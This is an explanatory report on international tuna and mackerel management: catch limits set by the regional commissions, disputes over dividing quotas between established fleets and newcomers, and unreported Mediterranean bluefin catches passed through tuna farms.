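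The new assessment supports a larger catch than in 2025, but a healthy rating describes the stock's size and does not by itself justify a limit of 59,000 tonnes. Under the 95 percent rule, that limit implies a NAFO total of about 62,100 tonnes, less than a quarter of what Canada allowed in 1988. Much depends on whether the latest stock estimate is more accurate than the one behind the 1988 limit.

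## Tuna limits in the Pacific and Indian Oceans

Several members of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) also opted out of its limits, and yellowfin tuna catches rose under plans that should have reduced them. The latest assessment nevertheless rates the stock as healthy. Bigeye in the western Pacific was also in better shape than scientists had thought. The Pacific bluefin stock did shrink to a few percent of its natural size, and it recovered after the countries that fish for it cut their catches.

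### Yellowfin in the Indian Ocean

In 2015 the IOTC's scientists were 94 percent certain that yellowfin was overfished and that fleets were still overfishing it. They advised cutting the catch by 20 percent from its 2014 level, to give the stock an even chance of recovering by 2024. The cuts that members adopted in 2016 came to only about 7 percent, according to *A case study on the management of yellowfin tuna* (Rattle, 2019), a report for the British conservation charity Blue Marine Foundation. They applied to nine fisheries and exempted about 70 others.

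| Fishery | Required change | Actual change in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| EU purse seine | −15% | −5% |
| South Korea purse seine | −15% | −28% |
| Seychelles purse seine | −15% | +7% |
| Taiwan longline | −10% | −26% |
| Sri Lanka longline | −10% | −25% |
| India gillnet | −10% | −15% |
| Iran gillnet | −10% | +33% |
| Maldives bait boats | −5% | −5% |
| Maldives handline | −5% | +1% |

Five of the nine met their targets, and two of those, the Taiwanese and Sri Lankan longline fleets, cut more than twice as much as the plan required. Larger catches by others among the nine, especially Iran, offset most of these cuts, so the group's combined catch fell by only 1 percent. The total catch of yellowfin, including the exempt fisheries, rose by 3 percent. According to Rattle, by 2019 the stock needed a 25 percent cut in catch.

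Members adopted further measures in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021, but catches from 2016 to 2022 were higher than in 2015, according to IPNLF's *Statement on the conclusion of the 30th Session*. IPNLF, a foundation that promotes pole-and-line tuna fishing, blames the small size of the cuts and the members that objected to them. Under IOTC rules, a measure binds no member if more than a third of the members object.

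In June 2021 the IOTC agreed on a total limit of 401,000 tonnes, but six members soon announced they would object (Saving Seafood, 2021). The plan became binding on everyone except India, Iran, Madagascar, Oman and Somalia (IOTC, 2025).

Scientists had warned that the Indian Ocean yellowfin tuna stock could collapse completely by 2026, The Grocer reported. Their 2024 assessment instead found that the stock was neither overfished nor subject to overfishing. The commission accepted this finding only after a further review, according to Mongabay's *Indian Ocean tuna regulator eases yellowfin fishing curbs amid sustainability concerns* (2026).

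The improvement probably owes little to the rebuilding plans, since members never made the cuts scientists asked for. More young fish than usual may have survived, or earlier assessments may have underestimated the stock. The new assessment may also be too optimistic. In IOTC's *Resolution 26/01 On establishing interim catch limits for yellowfin tuna*, members noted uncertainty about the numbers of young fish and about the catch rates scientists use to track the stock. They also noted that the 2024 catch was above the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), and that continued catches above that level would shrink the spawning stock.

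### The 2026 yellowfin limit

The scientists advised a limit of no more than about 421,000 tonnes, their middle estimate of the maximum sustainable yield, which they put between 416,000 and 430,000 tonnes. In May 2026 members set the limit at 436,867 tonnes for each of the next two years, 4 percent above the advice.

Fleets could catch more than that without breaking the rules. Ten members have no catch limit of their own, and each can take 3,000 tonnes a year before the commission gives it one. That comes to 30,000 tonnes, but the overall limit sets aside only 4,000 for them. If they used the full allowance and everyone else caught exactly their quota, the total would be 462,867 tonnes, 10 percent above the advice. Oman also has until the end of 2031 to reduce its catch to its quota of 25,000 tonnes. *IOTC Advances Several Monitoring and Bycatch Priorities While Tuna Conservation Challenges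 Remain*, from the International Seafood Sustainability Foundation (ISSF), a nonprofit that works with tuna companies, also criticizes how much fleets could catch.

Fleets would still have to reduce their catch to comply with the limit. Europêche, which lobbies for the European fishing industry, put the current catch at 489,742 tonnes, according to FiskerForum, so they would have to catch 11 percent less. IPNLF said that many negotiators mainly wanted a system that covered all catches and that every member would accept. The 2021 plan supports their view, because its limit of 401,000 tonnes did little good while five members were not bound by it.

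The members therefore tried to discourage objections. Those that accept the limit may not make chartering agreements with an objector or transfer quota to it, and should avoid exporting fishing vessels to it. The whole measure also lapses if objectors' quotas make up 15 percent or more of the limit, which is about 65,530 tonnes.

Three of the five members that had opted out in 2021 objected again anyway. In circulars ten days apart in July 2026, IOTC (2026) announced objections from India and Somalia. Oman had also objected by late November, according to Oman Observer's *Oman seeks review of Indian Ocean yellowfin tuna catch limits* (2026). The three members' quotas total 55,000 tonnes, or 12.6 percent of the limit. If no other member objected, that total was about 10,500 tonnes short of the amount that would have ended the measure, a gap smaller than Mauritius's quota.

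In August Japan's delegation had warned, in a letter that IOTC circulated, that such objections discourage compromise in later talks. The complaint is reasonable, because the other members had already accepted a limit above the scientific advice to get the objectors to agree.

### Floating devices

A related dispute concerns drifting fish aggregating devices, which are rafts fitted with satellite buoys. Tuna gather under them, and purse seiners return to net the whole school. The crews mostly want skipjack, a small, plentiful tuna sold in cans, but the nets also catch young yellowfin and bigeye that have not yet bred.

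The Maldives and other coastal states have pushed for stricter management of Indian Ocean tuna. EU objections have hindered efforts to regulate fish aggregating devices, according to Moosa (2026), in *Maldives chairs tuna commission, watches EU walk away with larger quota*. Saving Seafood reported that commission members again failed to agree on the devices in 2023. Members adopted rules in 2024, but some objected to them.

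Nobody proposed new restrictions on the devices in 2026, but the yellowfin measure puts some pressure on members that rejected the 2024 rules. From 2027, these members may use three supply vessels, the boats that tend the devices, only if the three together serve at least 12 purse seiners, rising to 15 from 2029. The EU received the largest yellowfin quota, 73,078 tonnes, compared with 47,195 for the Maldives.

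### Bigeye and limits on fishing effort

The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) has no total catch limit for bigeye tuna. By one count, its members followed scientific advice only 17 percent of the time. In 2014 the commission's scientists advised cutting fishing mortality by 36 percent from its 2008 to 2011 average, which was about 1.56 times the rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield (MSY).

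A catch limit for bigeye alone is hard to apply because each type of gear takes several species. Longliners catch adult bigeye and yellowfin, while purse seiners fishing for skipjack also catch the young of both. The commission therefore relies heavily on limits on fishing effort rather than on catch. It bans fishing around floating devices for part of the year and restricts purse seiners' fishing days, though it does set bigeye catch limits for longline fleets. Several island states run their own system, the Vessel Day Scheme, which sells boat owners a limited number of fishing days in the waters those states control.

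The share of a stock that fleets catch in a year depends on the number of days they fish (E) and the share they catch per day (q). Under the logistic model from the first section, a stock fished at a constant share settles at:

B = K(1 − qE/r)

If fleets take 30 percent of an invented stock each year (intrinsic growth rate 0.4 per year, carrying capacity 400,000 tonnes), it settles at 100,000 tonnes, whether it starts at 100,000 or 80,000. A fixed catch of 30,000 tonnes a year would empty the stock that starts at 80,000. When fish become scarce, the same number of fishing days brings in fewer of them, so a limit on days partly corrects for a mistaken estimate of the stock's size.

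Limits on fishing days weaken as boats improve, because q rises. Suppose managers allow enough days to take 20 percent of the stock a year, the MSY rate, and better equipment raises the catch per day by 3 percent a year. After ten years the same number of days takes about 27 percent, and the stock would settle at about 131,000 tonnes instead of 200,000. Managers have to keep cutting days to hold fishing pressure steady.

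Effort limits also determine which countries lose income to conservation. Most western Pacific tuna fishing takes place in the waters of small island states, some of which get up to 75 percent of their government income from it, according to Seto and Hanich. A ban on floating devices there protects young bigeye, but it costs the islands fishing revenue, and longline fleets from richer countries may catch the bigeye once they have grown. The WCPFC's treaty forbids shifting a disproportionate share of the conservation burden onto developing countries.

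At the 2017 Manila meeting, the Pacific island states wanted measures that would not put most of the burden on them. Members agreed to ban fish aggregating devices for three months in national waters and five months on the high seas, where a ban harms the islands less.

The scientists had changed their view of bigeye a few months before the meeting. Their 2017 assessment found that the stock was probably neither overfished nor subject to overfishing. Much of the change came from new research on how bigeye grow. The fleets had not made a 36 percent cut in the meantime.

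In December 2026 members agreed on a target for bigeye of about 94 percent of its average level in 2012 to 2015, according to the Pacific Islands News Association's *WCPFC23 closes with progress on bigeye tuna and interim arrangements* (2026). The target is slightly below the stock's level in the years when scientists were asking for the 36 percent cut, which shows how much newer assessments have changed the goal.

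The commission's members did not adopt a management procedure to go with the target. The 17 members of the Forum Fisheries Agency, which represents Pacific island states, Australia and New Zealand, said they were disappointed but welcomed the target. The commission's outgoing chair, Josie Tamate, called the meeting "a hard one", according to PINA's *Dr Tamate hails WCPFC23 gains despite deadlock on Albacore allocations* (2026).

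### Closed seasons in the eastern Pacific

The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC), which manages tuna from Canada to Chile, depends mainly on closed seasons. From 2018 to 2024, larger purse seiners in its area had to stop fishing for 72 days a year. A closure is easier to check than a catch, because a boat in port is not fishing. But it limits the days each boat can fish, not the number or size of boats. If the fleet's fishing power grows by 10 percent, the closure must lengthen from 72 days to about 99 to keep total effort the same.

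In September 2026 IATTC members considered a common rule for bigeye, yellowfin and skipjack under which signs of decline in any one species would trigger restrictions on all three. This would suit boats that catch the species together. The members failed to agree, according to *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help* (De Augustinis, 2026). The IATTC assesses all three stocks as healthy, and fleets caught about 548,000 tonnes of them from January to August.

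Industry groups had asked for such a rule, including the Global Tuna Alliance, which said buyers worried that the commission was falling behind others. But the IATTC requires consensus, so support from buyers and most members is not enough. A shared trigger would also require boat owners to stop catching plentiful skipjack when bigeye declines, a large concession while all three stocks are doing well.

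### The recovery of Pacific bluefin

Pacific bluefin is a single population that crosses the ocean, so the WCPFC and the IATTC both regulate it. By 2016 it had fallen to 2.6 percent of its historic size. WCPFC members had already agreed to halve their catch of fish under 30 kilograms from the 2002 to 2004 average, and in 2017 the IATTC approved a rebuilding plan. A 2024 assessment put the spawning stock at about 23 percent of its unfished level in 2022, above the 20 percent that the two commissions had aimed to reach by 2034.

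In September 2026, after ten years of research and negotiation, the IATTC adopted a long-term harvest rule for Pacific bluefin tuna that Japan, the United States and Mexico had proposed. It allows slightly larger catches now and reduces them automatically if the stock declines again. The WCPFC adopted an identical rule in December (Ligaiula 2026, *WCPFC23 adopts new management rules for Pacific bluefin tuna*), so both commissions will apply it from 1 January 2027.

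The negotiators had some advantages. Few countries catch much Pacific bluefin, and those countries met in a joint working group before taking a proposal to the full commissions. The stock had also fallen so low that nobody could plausibly argue for waiting. Protecting young fish brings quick results, because each survivor gains a great deal of weight before it breeds. Far more countries fish for bigeye and yellowfin, and neither faces a comparable crisis in the Pacific.

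### Why many tuna stocks are healthy

Stocks at healthy levels supplied 97 percent of the world's tuna catch in January 2026, up from 70 percent in 2011, according to ISSF's *97% of Global Tuna Catch Comes from Stocks at Healthy Abundance Levels* (2026). Of 23 major stocks, 17 were healthy, six were at an intermediate level and none was overfished. In *More Tuna Stocks Meet MSC Sustainability Criteria in 2026 Assessment*, ISSF also found that 16 of the 23 met the Marine Stewardship Council's standard for sustainable stocks, up from 12 a year earlier.

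ISSF credits better science and management for the improvement. Pacific bluefin is evidence for this, and stocks with a management procedure now supply about 52 percent of the catch. But one new assessment can also considerably change the share of the catch that comes from healthy stocks. Indian Ocean yellowfin, which makes up about 8 percent of the world tuna catch, was reclassified from overfished to healthy without the cuts that scientists had advised.

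Biology explains part of the result, because the same excess fishing does far less harm to a fast-growing tuna than to a slow-growing one. Skipjack, which makes up 58 percent of the catch, can breed at about a year old. In the logistic model, if fleets take 30 percent of a stock each year, it settles at 70 percent of its unfished size when its maximum yearly growth rate, r, is 1, and at 25 percent when r is 0.4. The stock dies out when r is below 0.3. Bluefin species mature later but make up only 1 percent of the catch, so the global percentage barely reflects their condition.

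Events that no commission planned also helped some stocks. Rattle recounts that the yellowfin catch in the Indian Ocean reached a record 527,602 tonnes in 2004, then fell sharply from 2007 to 2011 because of piracy. The drop came too early to explain the 2024 assessment by itself, since scientists still considered the stock overfished in 2015, but the stock might have been in worse condition without it.

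For western Pacific bigeye, and perhaps for Indian Ocean yellowfin, the advice was also more cautious than necessary. Members that ignored it did less damage than the scientists had predicted, but they had no better estimate, and the advice could instead have been too lax, as it was for northern cod.

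## Dividing the catch limit between established fishing countries and newcomers

Indian Ocean countries agreed on a yellowfin limit in 2026 partly by giving reluctant members quotas they might accept, and the total exceeded the scientific advice. In the Atlantic, governments have failed for years to agree on how to divide the yellowfin tuna and mackerel catches, and fleets have caught far more than the limit or the advice allows.

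### Grounds for claiming a share

Established fishing countries usually want quotas in proportion to their past catch, averaged over an agreed set of years called the reference period. Coastal states point out that the fish live or breed in their waters. Some governments argue that they depend on fishing for much of their income or employment. Developing countries say they need room to build fleets they could not afford earlier. Canada and the EU combined several of these arguments when they fought over turbot in 1995.

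Suppose three countries share a catch limit of 40,000 tonnes. A and B have large fleets that each took 45 percent of past catches. C is a developing country whose few boats took 10 percent, but 60 percent of the fish live in its waters. C would get 4,000 tonnes if the limit were divided by past catches and 24,000 tonnes if it were divided by where the fish live.

| Country | Share of past catch | Share of fish in its waters | Quota by past catch | Quota by location | Quota if both count equally |
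|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 10% | 18,000 t | 4,000 t | 11,000 t |
| B | 45% | 30% | 18,000 t | 12,000 t | 15,000 t |
| C | 10% | 60% | 4,000 t | 24,000 t | 14,000 t |

If each country insists on dividing the catch by the rule that suits it best, their claims add up to 60,000 tonnes, 50% more than the limit. At least one country then has to accept less, or the delegates can raise the limit to fit the claims. If neither happens, each country may catch what it thinks it deserves.

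### How past catch rewards heavy fishing

Suppose the three countries settle on past catch. The quotas then depend on how each of them behaved during the reference period.

| During the reference period | Yearly catch of A, B and C | Later quotas of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| All three fish as usual | 45,000 t, 45,000 t, 10,000 t | 18,000 t, 18,000 t, 4,000 t |
| B cuts its catch to protect the stock | 45,000 t, 25,000 t, 10,000 t | 22,500 t, 12,500 t, 5,000 t |
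| B cuts its catch and A fishes harder | 65,000 t, 25,000 t, 10,000 t | 26,000 t, 10,000 t, 4,000 t |

For as long as the shares last, B loses 5,500 tonnes a year because of its own restraint and another 2,500 because of A's extra fishing. A does the most damage to the stock and gets almost two-thirds of the limit.

A government that sees a limit coming therefore has a reason to fish harder before the cut-off. One extra tonne caught in a single year of the reference period raises a country's yearly quota by approximately:

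(L / C) × (1 − s) / n

L is the coming catch limit, C is the total yearly catch, s is the country's share of that catch and n is the number of years in the reference period. For country A in the first row, with a five-year period, the formula gives 0.4 × 0.55 / 5, or 0.044 tonnes a year. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a permanent gain of that size is worth about 1.1 tonnes today. The future quota is worth slightly more than the fish itself, so country A could gain overall by sending out boats that lose money. For country C, which starts with a small share, the gain is worth about 1.8 tonnes.

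Using only years that have already passed removes this incentive, as long as nobody expects the years to change later. Governments can still try to revise their records, as several did for bluefin in 1998.

### The two cases

Established fleets argue that they invested in the fishery and bore the cuts that rebuilt it. Europêche's *ICCAT* (2025) describes the "tremendous efforts" of European bluefin fishers, who got less of the recovery than they expected. Fleets do have less reason to accept such cuts if they expect to share the recovery with newcomers. For bluefin, the argument is less convincing as a claim about fairness, because the EU had backed the high limits that made deeper cuts necessary.

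Developing coastal states say that basing shares on past catches preserves the advantage of the countries that could afford boats first. A country with a small quota has little reason to build a fleet, so it will have few catches to cite at the next negotiation. In talks on Atlantic yellowfin in May 2026, Senegal objected to counting catches from 2015 because many developing countries had not yet built up their fisheries, according to ICCAT's *Report of the Second Intersessional Meeting of Panel 1* (2026). Nicaragua, which has no active fishery for the species, wanted a guaranteed percentage for small harvesters. Japan accepted that such countries have a right to develop, but opposed giving quotas to those with neither the boats nor plans for them.

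The two camps are not simply rich countries and poor ones. The United States said at the same meeting that it could not accept restrictions on the growth of its yellowfin fishery, partly because it already protected young fish. Japan called this position incompatible with collective management. A developing country's quota does not necessarily go to local owners, either. El Salvador's delegation, for example, included two representatives of the Calvo tuna group with addresses in Madrid.

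### Bluefin: small shares for four newcomers

In November 2025 ICCAT raised the eastern bluefin limit for 2026 to 2028 by 19.3 percent, to 48,403 tonnes (ICCAT 2025). Before the decision, Spain, supported by Portugal and Cyprus, asked the European Commission not to reopen the division of the stock, according to Agence Europe's *Spain calls for an increase in bluefin tuna quotas in Atlantic*. The European Union's *Draft allocation scheme for bluefin tuna in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean* (2025) would have raised most quotas in line with the total, frozen those of members that caught less than half their allowance, and kept a small reserve.

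Members also admitted Mauritania, Namibia, Panama and Senegal to the fishery and gave each a quota of 55 tonnes. The table compares some of the quotas before transfers and carryovers. Its figures come from ICCAT's *Report of the Intersessional Meeting of Panel 2* (2026), Agence Europe's *ICCAT increases bluefin tuna catch quotas for EU fleet by 16%* (2025) and, for Japan's 2025 quota, an earlier ICCAT panel report. The 2025 figures for Norway and Britain are calculated from the amounts they carried over.

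| Member | 2025 quota | 2026 quota | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 21,503 t | 25,165 t | +17% |
| Japan | 3,114 t | 3,559 t | +14% |
| Norway | 368 t | 461 t | +25% |
| Britain | 63 t | 231 t | +266% |
| Four newcomers together | 0 t | 220 t | new |

The EU's share fell from about 53 percent to 52 percent. If its quota had grown as fast as the total, it would have received roughly 490 tonnes more, which is over twice what the newcomers got. Much of that difference therefore went to countries that already had quotas, such as Britain. Europêche still called the concession a "worrying precedent" and objected particularly to Senegal, citing its management of tropical tuna quotas.

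None of the newcomers planned to fish for bluefin in 2026. Mauritania transferred its whole quota to Turkey, while Namibia and Panama transferred theirs to Morocco. Panama said it wanted to take part but its quota was too small to fish profitably. Senegal kept its quota to cover bluefin that its boats catch by accident. Several members said the drafters of the rules had not foreseen countries asking for a quota and then transferring all of it.

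This dispute did not push the catch limit above the scientific advice. ICCAT already had a management procedure that set the total, so delegates could only argue about shares. Because the total rose, the EU could give up part of its share and still catch more fish. In 2002, when the commission had no such procedure, it apparently met new claims by raising the limit.

### Yellowfin: a limit without quotas

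ICCAT limits the yearly catch of Atlantic yellowfin to 110,000 tonnes but has never divided that total among its members, so no country has a quota to exceed. Catches have averaged about 141,000 tonnes, 28 percent over the limit. Bylett (2026) reports in *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* that fleets have exceeded the limit for 12 years.

That complicates the choice of a reference period. At the May 2026 talks, some delegates opposed rewarding catches from years when the total was over the limit. Japan replied that no individual country had exceeded anything. The main proposals differed on both the total and the years to count:

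| Proposal | Catch limit | Catches that count | Provision for small harvesters |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 110,000 t | Average of 2022 to 2024 | 10% of the limit |
| European Union | 125,000 t | 2015 to 2024 | 8,076 t, about 6.5% |
| Guatemala and seven other Latin American and Caribbean countries | 130,000 t | Best five years out of ten | Separate group, with a review if catches pass 3,500 t |

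Each choice of years favours some members over others. Morocco's catches had grown since 2022, so it wanted the last four years, including 2025. The EU preferred a longer period because limits on bigeye, which its boats catch along with yellowfin, had recently held down its yellowfin catch. As long as recent years might count, every government has a reason to keep its catches high.

The disagreement also affects the proposed total. Guatemala defended its proposed limit of 130,000 tonnes as a gradual adjustment, noting that catches were already over the current limit. Fleets exceed the limit because they have no quotas, and governments then cite those catches to argue for a higher one. South Korea's plan would cut the average catch of 141,000 tonnes by 22 percent, the EU's by 11 percent and Guatemala's by 8 percent.

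A higher limit can still have scientific support. ICCAT's scientists estimated that a catch of 125,000 tonnes had a 55 percent chance of leaving the stock neither overfished nor subject to overfishing in 2034. Their chairman put the break-even point at about 129,000 tonnes, but the scientific committee had not reviewed that figure. Both estimates depend on assumptions about catches since 2023, and several delegations worried that actual catches had been higher than assumed.

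Members again failed to divide the yellowfin stock when they met in Vilamoura, Portugal, in November 2026. Europêche complained that delegates saw no common text until the eve of the last day and never set up a working group to settle their differences. Mattu (2026) reports in *More Tuna for Belize Under New Atlantic Agreement* that Belize obtained a larger bigeye allocation at the same meeting. Bigeye already has country limits, and adjusting an existing division is probably easier than creating one. Scientists will assess yellowfin again in 2027, and if they recommend a lower total, negotiators will have less to divide.

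### Mackerel: quotas without an agreed total

Six coastal parties share Northeast Atlantic mackerel: the EU, Britain, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland. Russia fishes the stock too, mostly in international waters. The coastal parties have tried to agree on a total catch and how to divide it.

For some years the agreed total stayed close to the advice. In 2008 it was 458,000 tonnes, against an advised range of 349,000 to 456,000, according to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025). But mackerel had begun to spend the summer farther north and west, and the old division left little for the countries there. Iceland's catch rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 112,286 in 2008 and 159,263 in 2011. Iceland could argue for a share because the fish were now in its waters, and each year of heavy fishing also gave it more catch history to cite.

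By 2010 countries were setting their own quotas. Together these came to 885,000 tonnes, 55 percent above the top of the advised range. Since then, catches have exceeded the advice by an average of 39 percent.

| Year | ICES advice | Sum of declared quotas | Quotas above advice | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 852,284 t | 1,199,103 t | 41% | 1,082,656 t |
| 2022 | 794,920 t | 1,188,227 t | 49% | 1,046,702 t |
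| 2023 | 782,066 t | 1,188,265 t | 52% | 1,056,526 t |
| 2024 | 739,386 t | 990,582 t | 34% | 897,701 t |
| 2025 | 576,958 t | 760,714 t | 32% | 755,143 t (forecast) |
| 2026 | 174,357 t | About 305,000 t for five countries alone | At least 75% | About 400,000 t (forecast) |

The sums include fish that countries carried over from one year to the next. A country that cut its own quota during these years would have weakened its claim to a share.

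In 2025 ICES put the spawning stock at 2.74 million tonnes, below the 3.07 million that it considers the minimum for reasonably good breeding. It cut its advice by 70 percent. In December Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a limit of 299,010 tonnes for 2026, as the UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) sets out. They assigned themselves 79.45 percent of it:

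| Country | Initial share | Share after transfers among the four |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 28.24% | 26.40% |
| Britain | 25.36% | 30.55% |
| Faroe Islands | 13.35% | 12.00% |
| Iceland | 12.50% | 10.50% |

This left about a fifth of the limit for the EU, Greenland and Russia. Russia alone set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, or 22.6 percent of the limit. Even without the EU and Greenland, the five countries' quotas added up to 102 percent of the limit.

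The limit was also 71 percent above the advice. The Faroese government said it followed ICES's principle for maximum sustainable yield, a defence that WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction* found striking. ICES had in fact calculated the figure, as one of several scenarios. It comes from a rule that lowers fishing pressure in proportion as the stock falls below a trigger level of 4.12 million tonnes:

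0.191 × 2.74 / 4.12 = 0.127

The first number is the fishing mortality that corresponds to maximum sustainable yield, and the result is the reduced rate for 2026. Because the stock was also below its minimum, ICES recommended an even lower rate of 0.072.

The difference in short-term risk between the ICES advice and the four countries' limit was fairly small. ICES gave the stock a 50 percent chance of still being below the minimum in 2027 under its advice, 57 percent under the four countries' limit and 39 percent with no fishing. But the 57 percent figure assumed that all fleets combined would catch only 299,010 tonnes. A catch of about 435,000 tonnes, closer to what fleets were expected to take, raised the chance to 65 percent.

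Most members of the North East Atlantic Fisheries Commission opposed an EU proposal to follow the scientific advice (European Commission, *Regional fisheries management organisations (RFMOs)*). The European Commission then warned of "irreversible damage" (*European Commission warns of 'irreversible damage'*, 2025). The EU set a provisional quota for the first half of 2026 in line with the advice.

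The members did act together against Russia. According to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026), they capped its mackerel catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes from August 2026 and barred their own boats from refuelling Russian vessels that carried more or taking fish from them. Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and Iceland also closed their ports to such vessels. Russia used to take around 90 percent of its mackerel in international waters, so the cap could matter if the others enforce it, but it doesn't settle shares among the six coastal parties.

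Even without a full agreement, fleets were on course to catch about half as much in 2026 as in 2025. Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, attributes a slight recovery of the stock to this cut and to a fair number of young fish in *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026). The spawning stock reached 3.2 million tonnes, just above the minimum. ICES then doubled its catch advice to 352,938 tonnes for 2027, still 11 percent below the 2026 catch, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026). If fleets follow the advice, the stock has a 33 percent risk of being below the minimum again in 2028.

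Strong (2026) reports in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* that British fishers and processors welcomed the higher catch advice but urged a wider international agreement. The four-country arrangement runs through 2028, and its members say they will keep negotiating with the EU and Greenland.

### Attempts to settle the shares

In 2015, ICCAT's members adopted written criteria for dividing catches. Ten years later, the EU argued that the existing bluefin shares already reflected those criteria, but other members still asked for larger shares. A list of criteria settles little unless it includes a weight for each one. In the three-country example, moving one percentage point of weight from past catch to location gives C another 200 tonnes a year, so countries would continue the same argument by disputing the weights.

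A fixed formula avoids this as long as members accept it. ICCAT (2025) divides the western bluefin limit using percentages that change with the limit's size. The United States gets 54.02 percent of a limit below 2,413 tonnes and 49 percent of one above 2,660. Japan gets 17.64 percent below that range, 24.74 percent above it, and the entire increase in between. A member's share can therefore grow with the stock without reducing anyone else's tonnage. But only six members hold these shares, far fewer than the number that fish for yellowfin.

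Quota transfers let a country benefit from a share it cannot use. Iceland transferred 200 tonnes of its 2025 bluefin quota to the EU, according to the EU's fishing rules. Transfers partly address Japan's objection that quotas for countries without boats go to waste. But other fleets then catch fish that might otherwise have stayed in the water, and the newcomer gains no fleet or experience of its own.

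Another approach is to reserve part of the limit for small harvesters. ICCAT's 2024 bigeye limit of 73,011 tonnes included 6,100 tonnes for small-scale fishers, according to Agence Europe's *ICCAT ratifies management measures for tropical tuna stocks*. The EU wanted a similar reserve of 8,076 tonnes for yellowfin, under which a country would get its own limit only after catching more than 1,575 tonnes two years in a row. Six countries catching just under 1,575 tonnes each would together exceed the reserve without any of them getting an individual limit. Britain pointed out that, judging by the last five years, small harvesters were already catching more than the reserve.

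Indian Ocean countries have been negotiating a general formula for dividing catch limits since 2011. A central dispute is which country gets credit for past catches by foreign boats in a coastal state's waters. Distant fishing countries credit the catch to the country whose flag the boat flew, while many coastal states want it credited to the country whose waters the fish came from. If A had caught half of its 45,000 tonnes in C's waters, the coastal states' method would raise C's quota from 4,000 tonnes to 13,000 and halve A's to 9,000. The yellowfin quotas that the Indian Ocean commission adopted in 2026 are interim, which let members set limits for one stock without settling the dispute for all stocks.

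## Unreported bluefin catches and tuna farms in the Mediterranean

National catch quotas only work if each country counts what its boats catch. In the Mediterranean, governments failed to do this for bluefin tuna. By one estimate from ICCAT's scientists, fleets caught about 61,000 tonnes from the eastern stock in 2007, when the limit was 29,500 tonnes. When the scientists met in June 2008 to assess the stock, only Japan, Croatia and Turkey had reported their 2007 catches, a total of 3,816 tonnes.

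Much of the unreported catch passed through tuna farms. Fishers caged about 200 tonnes of live Mediterranean bluefin in 1997, and 20,000 to 25,000 tonnes a year from 2003.

### From the net to the Japanese market

According to *Capture-Based Aquaculture*, purse seine crews cooperate to find schools of bluefin, and they used spotter planes until ICCAT banned the planes. A crew supplying a farm moves the tuna alive from the net into a floating cage without hauling them on deck, and another boat tows the cage to the farm.

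Crews can't weigh a live school of tuna, so they have to estimate the number of fish and their average weight. If a boat nets 1,000 tuna averaging 150 kilograms, it has caught 150 tonnes. If the crew records 900 fish averaging 130 kilograms, the reported catch is 117 tonnes, and these two modest errors leave 33 tonnes unreported. *Mind the Gap* (Mielgo Bregazzi, 2011), a report for the Pew Environment Group, lists false or missing reports of fish transferred to farms among the main loopholes in the rules.

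Boats may deliver tuna to farms in another country. Some tuna in Croatian farms, for example, come from Italian and French waters. The government that should deduct the catch from its quota may therefore have no inspectors at the farm. Some farms also seem to accept tuna from boats with no quota, or more tuna than a boat's quota allows, according to *Trade-Based Estimation of Bluefin Tuna Catches in the Eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean* (Gagern, van den Bergh and Sumaila, 2013).

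Most farms fatten the tuna for several months and can pass off unreported catch as growth. Suppose a farm reports caging 100 tonnes and later sells 125 tonnes, explaining the difference as 25 percent growth. ICCAT's scientists long assumed that rate for six months in a cage, but in 2008 they measured farmed fish and found a gain of only 14.5 percent. At 14.5 percent, the farm must have started with about 109 tonnes, so it left about 9 tonnes unreported. Croatian farms are harder to check because they take much smaller fish and may keep them for two years. The smallest can gain more than 500 percent in weight in that time.

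Farms kill many of the fish in autumn and send most of the meat to Japan, where buyers pay more for fattier tuna, according to The Independent. Before shipping, workers remove the gills and guts and often cut the fish into fillets. To calculate the weight of the whole fish, officials multiply the weight of fillets by 1.67 and that of dressed fish (gutted, with the gills and part of the head removed) by 1.25. If a shipper declares 100 tonnes of fillets as dressed fish, officials therefore count 125 tonnes of tuna instead of 167.

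Trade records miss some bluefin. In May 2012, authorities found 40 tonnes that had been shipped from Italy to Spain as yellowfin, a cheaper tuna. Bluefin eaten in the country that caught it does not appear in customs records.

### More boats and cages than fish

*Race for the last bluefin* (2008), which the conservation group WWF commissioned from a tuna consultancy, counted 617 purse seiners in the Mediterranean, some of them missing from ICCAT's register. It estimated their potential catch at 54,783 tonnes a year, almost twice the 2008 limit for all types of boats combined.

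About 240 of these boats were Turkish, and many of them could fish for other species, so the total may exaggerate the pressure on bluefin. But ICCAT's scientists also found rapid growth, counting 83 large and 205 medium-sized purse seiners for the 2007 season, double their figures for 2004 and 2005.

The owners of new boats had a strong reason to cheat. WWF calculated that the 197 purse seiners built in the previous decade would together need 41,631 tonnes of bluefin a year to cover their costs and make a minimum profit, if they caught nothing else. That was about 1.3 times the quotas for the whole stock in 2007, including adjustments for earlier years. In one study that WWF cites, four Italian boats each caught more than three times their individual quotas in the summer of 2001.

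The farms had room for the extra fish. By July 2008 their registered capacity was about 64,000 tonnes. ICCAT's scientists calculated that filling the farms would take 51,000 to 57,000 tonnes of wild tuna, allowing for growth in the cages. That was up to twice the year's catch limit.

### Two ways to estimate the hidden catch

ICCAT's scientists estimated the 2007 catch from the size of the fleet. They grouped boats by gear and length, multiplied the number of boats in each group by the average yearly catch per boat, and added the results. They assumed that older purse seiners caught half as much as new ones of the same size. This gave 47,800 tonnes for the Mediterranean and 61,100 tonnes for the whole eastern stock.

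The weak point of this method is the average catch per boat, which came partly from the judgment of scientists who knew their own countries' fleets. If they overestimated that average by a fifth, the true catch was about 51,000 tonnes, still far above the limit.

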